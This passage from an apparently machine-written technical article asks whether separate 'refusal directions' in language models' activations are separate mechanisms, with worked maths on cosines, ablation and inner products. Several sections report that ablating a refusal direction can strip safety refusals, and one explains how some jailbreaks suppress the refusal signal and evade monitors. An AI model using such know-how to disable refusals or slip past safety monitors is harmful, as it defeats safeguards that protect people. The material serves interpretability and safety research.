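# Are two refusal directions separate mechanisms? Orthogonality and causal independence in language models

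## Refusal directions and three senses of independence

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, mostly those that would help someone do harm. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, look for what produces these refusals. Much of their work concerns refusal directions, which are directions in a model's internal activations that make the model refuse more when added and less when removed. Researchers have found more than one such direction in the same model. Whether two of them are separate mechanisms is a question about cause and effect. The angle between them is the easiest thing to measure, but it does not show whether they are separate mechanisms.

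### The residual stream and two interventions on it

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token position it keeps one long vector of numbers, which every layer reads from and adds to. This running vector is the residual stream. If $x^{(l)}$ is the vector as it enters layer $l$, then

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

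where $a^{(l)}$ is the output of the layer's attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and $m^{(l)}$ is the output of its feed-forward network, which takes the sum of the other two terms as input. Since layers only add, whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones until some layer cancels it. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to one another, found that models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, from which later layers read them. It describes these subspaces as communication channels, a notion it takes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues.

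The simplest way to find a refusal direction is to average. A researcher runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the second mean from the first:

$$v^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harm}}} x^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{safe}}} x^{(l)}(p)$$

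This is the difference-in-means direction, and it depends on the token position at which activations are averaged. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined two positions in three open models. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed tokens that a chat template appends, they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. Differences of means at the two positions gave two directions with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. (Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) Adding either direction could make the models refuse harmless requests, although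 in two of the three models the direction from the end of the instruction had a much weaker effect. Averaging alone can therefore produce two refusal directions, which raises the question of how they relate.

Additive steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and researchers usually intervene at a single layer. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced a version of it, Activation Addition, that builds the added vector from the contrast between activations on pairs of prompts. Directional ablation does the opposite and projects the direction out, so that nothing remains along it. With $\hat{r}$ for the direction scaled to length one,

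$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

Researchers normally ablate a direction at every layer, because later layers can write the component back if it is removed at only one layer (*From Behavior to Mechanism*, 2026). The same study shows why ablation needs a control. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one half of its test and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour under study survived. Ablating the fitted direction removed most of that behaviour. A change in wording is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a specific effect.

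Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, treat adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient to produce refusal, and ablating it as evidence on whether it is necessary. If a direction passes only the first test, adding it may make the model refuse by a route it would not ordinarily take.

### From one direction to several

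Later work starts from the claim that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, they found one difference-in-means direction that passed both tests. Ablating it sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. They presented this as an existence proof and left open what the direction means.

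Later measurements mostly confirm that removing one direction can greatly reduce refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that ablating a single global direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing one direction cut the refusal rate from 57.5% to zero in an OLMo-family model and from 100% to zero in a Qwen model, but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. That study edited the model at one layer, so the remaining refusal in Llama could come from later layers that restore the removed component or from a part of refusal that the direction never captured. The refusal rates alone do not show which.

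Other groups found more directions that control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found families of them in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama lines. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance and found them geometrically distinct. Results from Wang and colleagues remove some of the apparent conflict with Arditi and colleagues. For the refusals that safety training produces, a single dimension gave nearly as much control as larger subspaces, but different ways of extracting it yielded different directions that worked about equally well, so one direction can be enough without being the only one that works. For other kinds of refusal, such as turning down a harmless question when instructed to, even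 five dimensions did not give reliable control.

### Averaged and optimised directions

Wollschläger and colleagues found their directions by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, rather than by averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it towards an optimised direction, one that increases refusal when added, reduces it when ablated, and has little effect on the model's answers to harmless prompts.

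The two methods can find different directions because they use different criteria. A difference in means records whatever separates two sets of prompts on average, and harmful prompts may differ from harmless ones in topic and tone as well as in how the model responds. An optimised direction is chosen for its effect on the model's behaviour. Ablating the difference-in-means direction in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, lowered its score from 55.8 to 47.8 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4. Across seven models, the drop in score was about 40% smaller on average with the optimised directions, which suggests that the difference-in-means directions captured something besides refusal.

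Gradient descent may find a vector that works when a researcher intervenes on it but lies in a region that no input ever activates. Wollschläger and colleagues tested one of their directions and found that changing only the input text could make it show up less strongly in the activations. This shows that inputs can affect the direction, but not that the model relies on it for ordinary prompts. They also acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target outputs, which may limit how distinct the resulting mechanisms can be.

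In a search of this kind, a researcher who already has one refusal direction can also require the next to be orthogonal to it, meaning their inner product is zero, by removing the candidate's component along the known direction. Wollschläger and colleagues did this and found a refusal direction exactly orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. Their result shows that a direction with no component along the first can also control refusal. The orthogonality itself isn't evidence about how the model is organised, because the researchers imposed it.

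### Geometric, representational and mechanistic independence

Two directions are geometrically independent when they are orthogonal. Anyone who has the two vectors can check this without running the model again.

Two directions are representationally independent when ablating either one leaves the expression of the other inside the model unchanged. Wollschläger and colleagues define this formally, layer by layer. Two directions are mechanistically independent when they change refusal by separate routes, so that the effect of one does not depend on the other. A mechanism here is a part of the model's computation that can change refusal without working through the part it is being compared with.

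A hypothetical model shows how the first sense can hold while the others fail. Suppose an early layer writes along a direction $r$ whenever a prompt is harmful. A middle layer reads $r$ and writes along a second, orthogonal direction $v$, and the last layers produce refusal in proportion to $v$. Adding either direction raises refusal and ablating either lowers it, so both are refusal directions, and their cosine is zero. But $r$ affects refusal only through $v$, so ablating $r$ also stops the middle layer from writing along $v$. Ablating $v$ leaves $r$ unchanged because the model wrote $r$ earlier. The definition of representational independence therefore requires both ablations.

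In a modified example, two layers write $r$ and $v$ without reading each other's output, and a later layer refuses only when both are present. Ablating either direction doesn't change the expression of the other, so the pair is representationally independent. But once $v$ is ablated, ablating $r$ has no further effect on refusal. The effect of ablating one direction depends on whether the other is present, so the pair fails the mechanistic test. Experiments that ablate only one direction at a time cannot reveal this dependence.

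Two refusal directions can also have separate roles without being orthogonal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compares two directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT that are about 75° apart, one for refusing harmful requests and one for refusing self-reference requests. Ablating the features aligned with each direction selectively reduced the corresponding type of refusal. The paper bases its claim of distinct roles on these ablations, and notes that the angle between two directions does not by itself establish independence under intervention. The selective effects are good evidence that the model can lose one type of refusal while keeping much of the other, but they leave open whether the two share a later step.

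### Why the difference matters

A model may have more orthogonal refusal directions than refusal mechanisms. The residual stream has room for 1,536 orthogonal directions in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 5,120 in the 14-billion one. In every model they tested, Wollschläger and colleagues found sets of up to five orthogonal directions whose positive combinations also control refusal. Larger Qwen models supported larger sets. They suggest this may be because a residual stream with more dimensions leaves more room for distinct directions. If so, the number of directions reflects the size of the space at least as much as the number of ways the model refuses. They test separately how many independent mechanisms there are.

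A second direction improves a safety monitor's coverage only if an input can move one direction without moving the other. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests left both signals largely unchanged. A monitor that tracked only the refusal direction would be weakest against the jailbreaks that suppress the refusal signal. Their monitor, Latent Guard, uses the harmfulness signal. On jailbreaks that used persuasion against Qwen2, it classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. On jailbreaks that wrapped the request in a template, Latent Guard classified 53.5% correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified 91.4% correctly. Monitoring the harmfulness direction is therefore useful, but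 it does not replace a separate classifier.

A mistake about independence would do the most harm when a developer is trying to protect refusal, because making one refusal direction robust is enough only if nothing else influences that direction and no other route to refusal matters. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how safety fine-tuning changed the activations of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and split those changes into orthogonal directions. One dominant direction governed refusal. When they suppressed most of the smaller directions and left the dominant one alone, the activations along the dominant direction still shifted and refusal fell. This shows that a direction can be orthogonal to the dominant one and still influence it. Their method captures only what fine-tuning added, in one main case study, so the result doesn't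 establish how much refusal depends on such influences in general.

The available tests become progressively more demanding. The simplest measures the cosine between the two directions. The next makes the same comparison under an inner product that makes independently variable concepts orthogonal. Researchers can then ablate one direction and measure the other, first as an observation in later layers and then as a formal criterion. Finally, they can ablate both directions together and compare the answers and internal features associated with each direction.

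## What a cosine near zero does and does not show

Almost any two directions picked at random in a residual stream are nearly at right angles, because the stream has thousands of dimensions. A cosine similarity of 0.02 between two refusal directions is therefore not strong evidence that they are unrelated. To interpret the cosine, a researcher needs to compare it with the cosine between unrelated directions and the cosine between two estimates of the same direction.

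### The chance baseline

Take a fixed direction $v$ and a direction $u$ chosen uniformly at random, both scaled to length one in $d$ dimensions. A random direction has no preferred orientation, so rotating the coordinate system changes nothing, and the first axis may as well lie along $v$. The cosine between the two is then the first coordinate of $u$. Its mean is zero, because $u_1$ and $-u_1$ are equally likely. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to one and all have the same expected value, so each has an expected value of $1/d$:

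$$\mathbb{E}[u_1] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[u_1^2] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For the two Qwen 2.5 models mentioned earlier, with 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions, the standard deviations of the cosine are about 0.026 and 0.014. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the same derivation for 384 dimensions, where the standard deviation is 0.051, or about 2.9° on either side of a right angle.

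*Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) shows that the cosine between random directions is approximately normally distributed, so about 95% of random pairs fall within two standard deviations of zero. About 43% of random pairs have a cosine at least as far from zero as 0.02 in 1,536 dimensions, and about 15% do in 5,120 dimensions. A cosine of 0.02 is therefore within the range expected for unrelated directions.

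Comparing many directions at once makes it more likely that some pair will have a large cosine by chance. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives how the most extreme angles behave as the number of random vectors grows. For example, eleven directions form 55 pairs, and if all the directions were random, two or three pairs would be expected to fall outside the 95% range.

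This baseline assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, but directions extracted from activations are not. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that a difference-in-means direction in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model lay almost entirely in the plane of the two axes along which the activations varied most. If two directions are drawn at random from the same 16-dimensional subspace, the standard deviation of their cosine is $1/\sqrt{16} = 0.25$, however large the residual stream is.

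Difference-in-means directions can also overlap because of how researchers compute them. Suppose they compute two directions by subtracting the same harmless mean $\mu_0$, so that $r = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ and $v = \mu_2 - \mu_0$. If the three means are orthogonal to each other and equally long, the cosine of $r$ and $v$ is 0.5, and all of the overlap comes from $\mu_0$. Joad and colleagues used one pool of harmless prompts for most of their refusal categories, which may account for some of the similarity between their directions. A cosine well above chance therefore does not by itself show that two directions share anything related to refusal.

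### Estimation noise and the split-half check

Difference-in-means estimates come from a limited number of prompts, so two estimates of the same direction never agree perfectly. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses a split-half check to measure how closely they can agree. It estimates the same direction separately from each half of the patients in its training data and takes the cosine between the two estimates. It then compares the cosine between different directions with this reference value as well as with 1.

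The effect of noise is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let each estimate be the true direction plus an error, $\hat{r} = r + e$. If the errors come from separate prompts and are spread over many dimensions, they are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the true directions. The split-half cosine, or reliability, of $r$ is then

$$\rho_r \approx \frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2 + \lVert e\rVert^2}$$

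and the measured cosine between two different directions is

$$\cos(\hat{r}, \hat{v}) \approx \cos(r, v)\,\sqrt{\rho_r\,\rho_v}$$

Noise moves cosines towards zero, so two poorly estimated directions can look orthogonal when they are closely related. If each direction has a reliability of 0.6, a true cosine of 1 would appear as 0.6 and a true cosine of 0.3 as 0.18. The split-half value slightly underestimates the reliability of the final direction, since each half contains fewer prompts than the full set.

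Difference-in-means refusal directions have high reliability. Joad and colleagues repeatedly drew 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones from the same category and computed a direction from each sample. The mean cosine between directions from the same category ranged from 0.956 to 0.990. Some of that agreement comes from reusing prompts, since the hate speech category had at most 50 and any two samples of 32 therefore shared at least 14. *RAS* (2026) built refusal directions from five prompt sets and found a mean cosine of 0.939 over the ten pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.037. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain a cosine near zero between two such directions.

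Directions can be much less reliable in other settings. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studied emotion directions in a speech model, using recordings from ten speakers. With directions built from separate halves of the speakers, the two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, while anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60. Because these values are so close, the data seem to barely distinguish anger from surprise, although 0.60 would suggest clearly different directions if the two anger directions had a cosine near 1. Sadness was easier to distinguish, since its cosine with itself exceeded its cosine with any other emotion by a margin of 0.58. When all ten speakers contributed to every direction, the cosines between emotions rose, and about a third of the apparent similarity came from the shared voices. Two refusal directions should likewise come from separate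 prompts before they are compared.

Gradient descent starts from a random vector and may reach a different direction each time, so checking an optimised direction requires repeating the search from several starting points as well as splitting the prompts. If repeated searches for the same refusal direction produce nearly orthogonal vectors, a near-zero cosine between two optimised directions is unsurprising.

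### Orthogonal directions for dependent concepts

Even a well-estimated cosine near zero might be a by-product of how models learn. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, studied this in a simplified model of next-token prediction. A few yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a person is royal or whether a person is female, determine the next token. The concepts may depend on one another statistically, and a graph records these dependencies. The context reveals some of the concepts, and the language model must predict the rest.

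The language model represents each context $x$ as a vector $f(x)$ and each token $y$ as a vector $g(y)$, and it assigns probabilities according to their inner products. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the vectors of two tokens that differ only in concept $i$. The log-odds of concept $i$ in a given context are then

$$\log\frac{p(C_i = 1 \mid x)}{p(C_i = 0 \mid x)} = f(x)^{\top}\Delta_i$$

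When the context also reveals concept $j$, the context vector changes by $\delta_j$, and the log-odds of $i$ change by $\delta_j^{\top}\Delta_i$. If nothing in the graph connects $i$ and $j$, learning one does not change the odds of the other, so this inner product must be zero. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a model that has learned the correct probabilities. If the context and token vectors for each concept also point in the same direction, then $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ are orthogonal.

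Independent concepts lead to orthogonal directions under these conditions, but the converse does not hold. Jiang and colleagues generated random dependency graphs, drew the conditional probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and trained models on samples from them. Given enough dimensions, the directions for different concepts were nearly orthogonal whether or not the concepts depended on each other.

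Their suggested explanation is that the vectors become very long. When a context settles concept $i$, the correct probability of the opposite value is zero, so training keeps increasing the inner product between the context and token vectors for the same concept. A dependence between two concepts requires only a moderate inner product. Suppose revealing $j$ raises the probability of $i$ from 0.3 to 0.7, a change of about 1.7 in log-odds. If the same-concept inner product has grown to 20 and all the vectors are equally long, the cosine between the two concepts is about $1.7/20$, or 0.085. Further training would bring the cosine closer to zero without making the concepts less dependent.

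The same pattern appeared in LLaMA-2, where token differences for the same concept were partly aligned and those for different concepts were almost orthogonal. This is indirect evidence about refusal directions, because it concerns token vectors at the model's output and statistical dependence between concepts, not whether one part of the computation causally affects another. Jiang and colleagues also note that their assumptions can fail in real models. Still, the result suggests that near-orthogonality is common in trained models and is poor evidence that two concepts are unrelated.

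### Writing vectors and reading vectors

A cosine can also mislead because one feature can involve two different vectors. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the vector along which a model writes a feature from the vector with which a later step reads it. If feature $i$ has strength $z_i$ and writing vector $a_i$, the activation is

$$x = \sum_i z_i\,a_i$$

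A later step that reads feature $i$ with vector $b_i$ obtains

$$b_i^{\top}x = z_i\,b_i^{\top}a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,b_i^{\top}a_j$$

To recover $z_i$, the model needs $b_i^{\top}a_i$ close to 1 and $b_i^{\top}a_j$ close to 0, so each feature's reading vector $b_i$ must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' writing vectors $a_j$. This does not require two writing vectors to be orthogonal to each other, or a feature's own writing and reading vectors to be parallel.

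Garg and colleagues prove how far this can go. They start with nearly orthogonal vectors $c_i$, add a multiple of one common vector $a^*$ to make the writing vectors, and add the same multiple of another common vector $b^*$ to make the reading vectors:

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*$$

Because $a^*$ and $b^*$ are nearly orthogonal, the common parts barely affect the readings. With $\lambda = 3$, the writing and reading vectors of the same feature have a cosine of about 0.1, while the writing vectors of two different features have a cosine of about 0.9. Given enough dimensions, the construction can bring the first cosine arbitrarily close to 0 and the second arbitrarily close to 1. It can still store far more features than there are dimensions, as long as only a few are active at once.

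Long vectors make this possible. If no writing or reading vector is longer than $\gamma$, and each reading is accurate to within $\epsilon$, then the cosine between a feature's writing and reading vectors is at least $(1-\epsilon)/\gamma^2$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 and $\epsilon$ approaches 0, each feature's two vectors become parallel and the vectors of different features become orthogonal. People often have this case in mind when they compare directions by angle. But the bound loosens quickly as $\gamma$ grows. With negligible error and a maximum length of 1.1, it allows two different features to have writing vectors with a cosine of 0.56. No one has shown that refusal features in real models satisfy a tight bound of this kind.

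This matters for refusal directions because the usual methods may recover different vectors. If harmful and harmless prompts differ in only one feature, their difference in means is a multiple of its writing vector. An optimised direction depends on what later layers respond to, so it may lie closer to the reading vector. For example, the writing vector $a = (1, 0)$ and the reading vector $b = (1, 10)$ satisfy $b^{\top}a = 1$ and have a cosine of about 0.1. Adding either vector increases the reading, and ablating either one removes the feature's contribution to it. Both would pass as refusal directions and they are nearly orthogonal, although the model has only one refusal feature.

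Kazei found a similar pattern in refusals to answer questions beyond a model's knowledge, which may work differently from safety refusals. Directions he fitted to the activations had cosines of 0.33 to 0.59 with one another. A direction he optimised for its effect on the output had a cosine of 0.64 with one feature from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features. Cosines between the two groups were only 0.09 to 0.27, against a chance value of about 0.02. Yet adding a direction from either group made most of the wrong answers begin with refusal wording. The full answer was a refusal in about a third of cases, the same rate as when he supplied the opening words without changing the activations.

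That pattern suggests that the directions all act by selecting the first word, so their low cosines do not indicate separate mechanisms. But he tested only 30 wrong answers in the main comparison, too few to establish that the rates are equal. He also added the directions after the last layer, where any effect has to pass through the same output step.

### Cosine as a predictor of safety effects

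Cosine does predict some effects well. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, asked why steering a model towards traits such as sycophancy or openness also changes its refusals. They built nine steering vectors in each of six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then added each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a judge scores as answered. For each vector they computed

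$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{ASR}(1.5) - \text{ASR}(-1.5)}{3}$$

and for each model they regressed this slope on the vector's cosine with the refusal direction.

Vectors that pointed more towards refusal lowered the attack success rate more. With one simple jailbreak template, the correlation between a vector's cosine and its slope (the change in attack success rate per unit of steering strength) was between −0.92 and −0.95 in the five larger models, and the cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variance in the slopes. In the largest model, a vector whose cosine was 0.1 higher had a slope about 19 percentage points lower (regression coefficient −193). The smallest model showed no relationship under this template, but steering changed its attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average, so there was little variation to explain. With the plain prompts and with a second template, the correlation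 was strongly negative in all six models.

These are strong results, though each regression has only nine points. The cosines also fell into two groups, with some vectors pointing towards refusal and others away from it. A high correlation may therefore largely reflect the sign of the cosine and be weaker evidence about differences within each group.

The reason cosine works here is that it approximates a first-order effect. If $S(x)$ measures how strongly the model tends to refuse given activation $x$, a small step along $v$ changes it by

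$$S(x + \alpha v) - S(x) \approx \alpha\,\nabla S(x)^{\top}v$$

The gradient $\nabla S$ is the direction in which refusal increases fastest. If the refusal direction lies close to it, the cosine of $v$ with the refusal direction predicts whether $v$ raises or lowers refusal, and roughly by how much for vectors of similar length.

Two refusal directions pose a different problem, because both are already known to raise refusal. Suppose the gradient is $\hat{r} + \hat{v}$, where $\hat{r}$ and $\hat{v}$ are orthogonal. Both directions raise refusal equally and have a cosine of 0.71 with the gradient, but the model responds to one combined quantity. The zero cosine between $\hat{r}$ and $\hat{v}$ does not show whether the model combines them this way. The regression would also mispredict the pair, since it implies little effect for a vector orthogonal to the refusal direction. Wollschläger and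 colleagues found such a vector with a large effect.

Li and colleagues removed the component along the refusal direction from each steering vector before adding it, which made the cosine exactly zero. Averaged over the three prompt settings, the change in attack success rate shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, so most of the effect came from the part of the vector orthogonal to the refusal direction. The original cosine had predicted the size of the effect well because it was correlated with whatever else in the vectors affected refusal. Li and colleagues suggest that the remaining part may act on other safety-related directions, or that later layers may restore the component they removed.

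### High, middling and near-zero cosines

A cosine close to the split-half reliability gives no reason to treat the two vectors as different directions. At a cosine of 0.95, ablating one direction removes about 90% of the other's squared length, so an experiment on one largely tests the other too. The construction by Garg and colleagues shows that two features could still have almost the same writing vector, but finding them would require evidence about how later layers read them.

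Two directions with a moderate cosine overlap, but most of each lies outside the other. The squared cosine gives the shared fraction of squared length, so a cosine of 0.5 means 25% and 0.3 means 9%. In a Qwen model, *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) found a cosine of 0.3 to 0.5 between a refusal direction and an axis for predicting which of a model's competing priorities would prevail. Removing the refusal direction preserved most of that axis's predictive signal. The equivalent test for two refusal directions is to remove the first direction's component from the second and check whether the remainder still controls refusal. If it does, the first direction does not account for all of the second's effect. A shared harmless mean or shared prompts can also produce cosines in this range, so a researcher should rule those out before attributing the overlap to refusal.

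A near-zero cosine means little if either direction has low reliability, and even less if a researcher imposed orthogonality during the search. It also holds only for the ordinary inner product, since another choice can change the angle. If both directions are reliable and the researcher did not impose the result, the cosine does establish one thing about intervention. Ablating $r$ changes the component along $v$ as follows:

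$$\hat{v}^{\top}x' = \hat{v}^{\top}x - \cos(r, v)\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

When the cosine is zero, the second term is zero, so ablating $r$ doesn't change the component along $v$ at that point in the model. But the next layer computes its output from the altered activation $x'$, and the cosine doesn't limit how much that output changes along $v$.

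## Changing the inner product

Changing the inner product can change whether two refusal directions are orthogonal, but no inner product can show whether two directions that both raise refusal are separate mechanisms. The cosines discussed so far use the Euclidean inner product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes the causal inner product, the best-developed candidate for making the angle a test of independence. It gives sensible angles for simple word contrasts at a model's output, but its theory does not cover the middle layers where refusal directions act.

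### Angles and changes of coordinates

Every inner product on a vector space corresponds to a matrix $M$ that is symmetric and gives every non-zero vector a positive length:

$$\langle u, v\rangle_M = u^{\top}Mv, \qquad \cos_M(u,v) = \frac{u^{\top}Mv}{\sqrt{u^{\top}Mu}\,\sqrt{v^{\top}Mv}}$$

The Euclidean inner product is the case where $M$ is the identity matrix. Choosing another $M$ changes angles in the same way as a change of coordinates. If an invertible matrix $A$ maps every activation $h$ to $Ah$, the Euclidean inner product of $Au$ and $Av$ is $u^{\top}A^{\top}Av$, which is the inner product of $u$ and $v$ with $M = A^{\top}A$.

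The vectors $u = (1, 1)$ and $v = (1, -1)$ are at right angles. Halving the first coordinate of every vector turns them into $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, -1)$, which have a cosine of −0.6 and an angle of about 127°. This rescaling changes lengths and angles, but lines remain lines, subspaces keep their dimension, and a vector that was inside a subspace is still inside that subspace's image.

For any two directions that are not parallel, some inner product makes them orthogonal. We can construct one by choosing a basis that contains both directions and defining the basis vectors to be orthogonal. Other choices of $M$ give the same pair any cosine between −1 and 1. A cosine of zero therefore means little without a reason for choosing that inner product.

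How far the choice matters in a given case depends on how unevenly $M$ stretches the space. If the largest eigenvalue of $M$ is $\kappa$ times the smallest, two directions that are orthogonal in the Euclidean sense satisfy

$$|\cos_M(u, v)| \le \frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1}$$

Halving one coordinate gives $\kappa = 4$ and a limit of 0.6, so the pair above is the worst case. With $\kappa = 1.5$ the limit is 0.2.

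Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a model's representations is incomplete unless we specify which group of coordinate changes should leave it true. Arbitrary invertible maps, with or without a shift of the origin, preserve lines, subspaces and whether one subspace contains another. Only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling preserve angles, and of these, uniform rescaling changes lengths. Reporting that two refusal directions are orthogonal therefore assumes more structure than reporting that they span a plane.

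Studies of refusal often change these assumptions partway through. Yao and colleagues point out that Arditi and colleagues both added and ablated the same difference-in-means vector, but its length affected only the addition because they scaled it to length one before ablating it. Wollschläger and colleagues explicitly scaled their optimised direction to the length of the difference-in-means direction before adding it.

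Directional ablation also depends on the inner product, because it has to decide how much of an activation lies along a direction. For a general $M$ it becomes

$$x' = x - \frac{r^{\top}Mx}{r^{\top}Mr}\,r$$

Ablating $u = (1,1)$ from $x = (2, 0)$ gives $(1, -1)$ under the Euclidean inner product. Under the inner product that halves each vector's first coordinate before taking the dot product, it gives $(1.6, -0.4)$. Adding a multiple of $u$ does not depend on the inner product. The standard ablation experiments on refusal therefore assume the Euclidean inner product, and a researcher who uses a different one to measure the angle between directions would need to reconsider that assumption.

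### The symmetry of attention

Some changes of coordinates leave everything a model computes unchanged. If such a change alters a cosine, the cosine describes one way of writing down the model's parameters and not the function they compute. Attention has a freedom of this kind. Each attention head uses matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to turn residual stream vectors into a query $q$ and a key $k$, and the score $q^{\top}k$ determines how much one position attends to another. Replace $W_Q$ with $\Lambda W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $\Lambda^{-\top}W_K$, for any invertible $\Lambda$, and the score stays the same:

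$$(\Lambda q)^{\top}(\Lambda^{-\top}k) = q^{\top}k$$

This replacement can greatly change the cosine between two keys without changing the model's outputs. Rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding token positions, restrict $\Lambda$ to rotating and rescaling each pair of coordinates separately. Yao and colleagues show that cosines can still change under this restriction. The model's function therefore does not determine the angle between two keys or two queries.

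This argument does not apply to refusal directions, because they lie in the residual stream. An attention head forms its queries and keys after reading the stream, so the replacement does not change the stream. Yao and colleagues conclude that this symmetry does not rule out any claim about angles in the stream.

There is also a modest reason to favour the Euclidean inner product in the residual stream. Most current open chat models divide each residual stream vector by its root-mean-square size before a layer reads it. Stretching some coordinates more than others would change that size, and the model could not in general compensate by adjusting its other weights. This means only that the Euclidean length of a whole activation affects the computation, not that orthogonal directions represent separate concepts or mechanisms.

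Yao and colleagues also consider the reply that a researcher has one trained model, and its geometry is a fact even if other parameters would compute the same function. They accept this, but add that anyone who attributes the geometry to more than that one model has to show that it is stable across training runs. A researcher would need this evidence to claim that language models in general keep two refusal directions orthogonal, but not to claim that one released model does.

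### Causal separability

Park and colleagues looked for an inner product whose angles carry meaning, starting from the model's output. They write $\lambda(x)$ and $\gamma(y)$ for the context and word vectors that Jiang and colleagues call $f(x)$ and $g(y)$, and they call $\gamma(y)$ the unembedding vector of the word $y$. The probability of the next word is

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\right)$$

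Replacing every $\gamma(y)$ with $A\gamma(y)$ and every $\lambda(x)$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it does not determine an inner product for them. Park and colleagues therefore needed a further principle to choose one.

They took it from the idea that a concept is something that can change while everything else stays fixed. For example, "king" and "queen" differ only in the concept male→female, as do "man" and "woman". If the differences $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ point the same way, that shared direction $\bar\gamma_W$ represents the concept $W$ among the unembedding vectors.

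Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely, so that a word exists for every combination of their values. Male→female and English→French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word cannot take their values independently. A causal inner product is one that makes every causally separable pair orthogonal:

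$$\langle \bar\gamma_W, \bar\gamma_Z\rangle_C = 0$$

Here, "causal" refers to concepts as causes of the output word, and whether two concepts are causally separable depends on which words exist. Two separable concepts may still depend on the same attention heads and feed-forward layers, so they need not involve separate mechanisms in the sense that matters for refusal.

### From reading vectors to steering vectors

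As in Jiang and colleagues' model, the vector $\bar\gamma_W$ reads a concept from a context, since the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are proportional to $\lambda(x)^{\top}\bar\gamma_W$. Steering needs another vector, $\bar\lambda_W$, that changes the concept when added to $\lambda(x)$ and leaves every causally separable concept $Z$ alone. The two requirements are

$$\bar\lambda_W^{\top}\bar\gamma_W > 0, \qquad \bar\lambda_W^{\top}\bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

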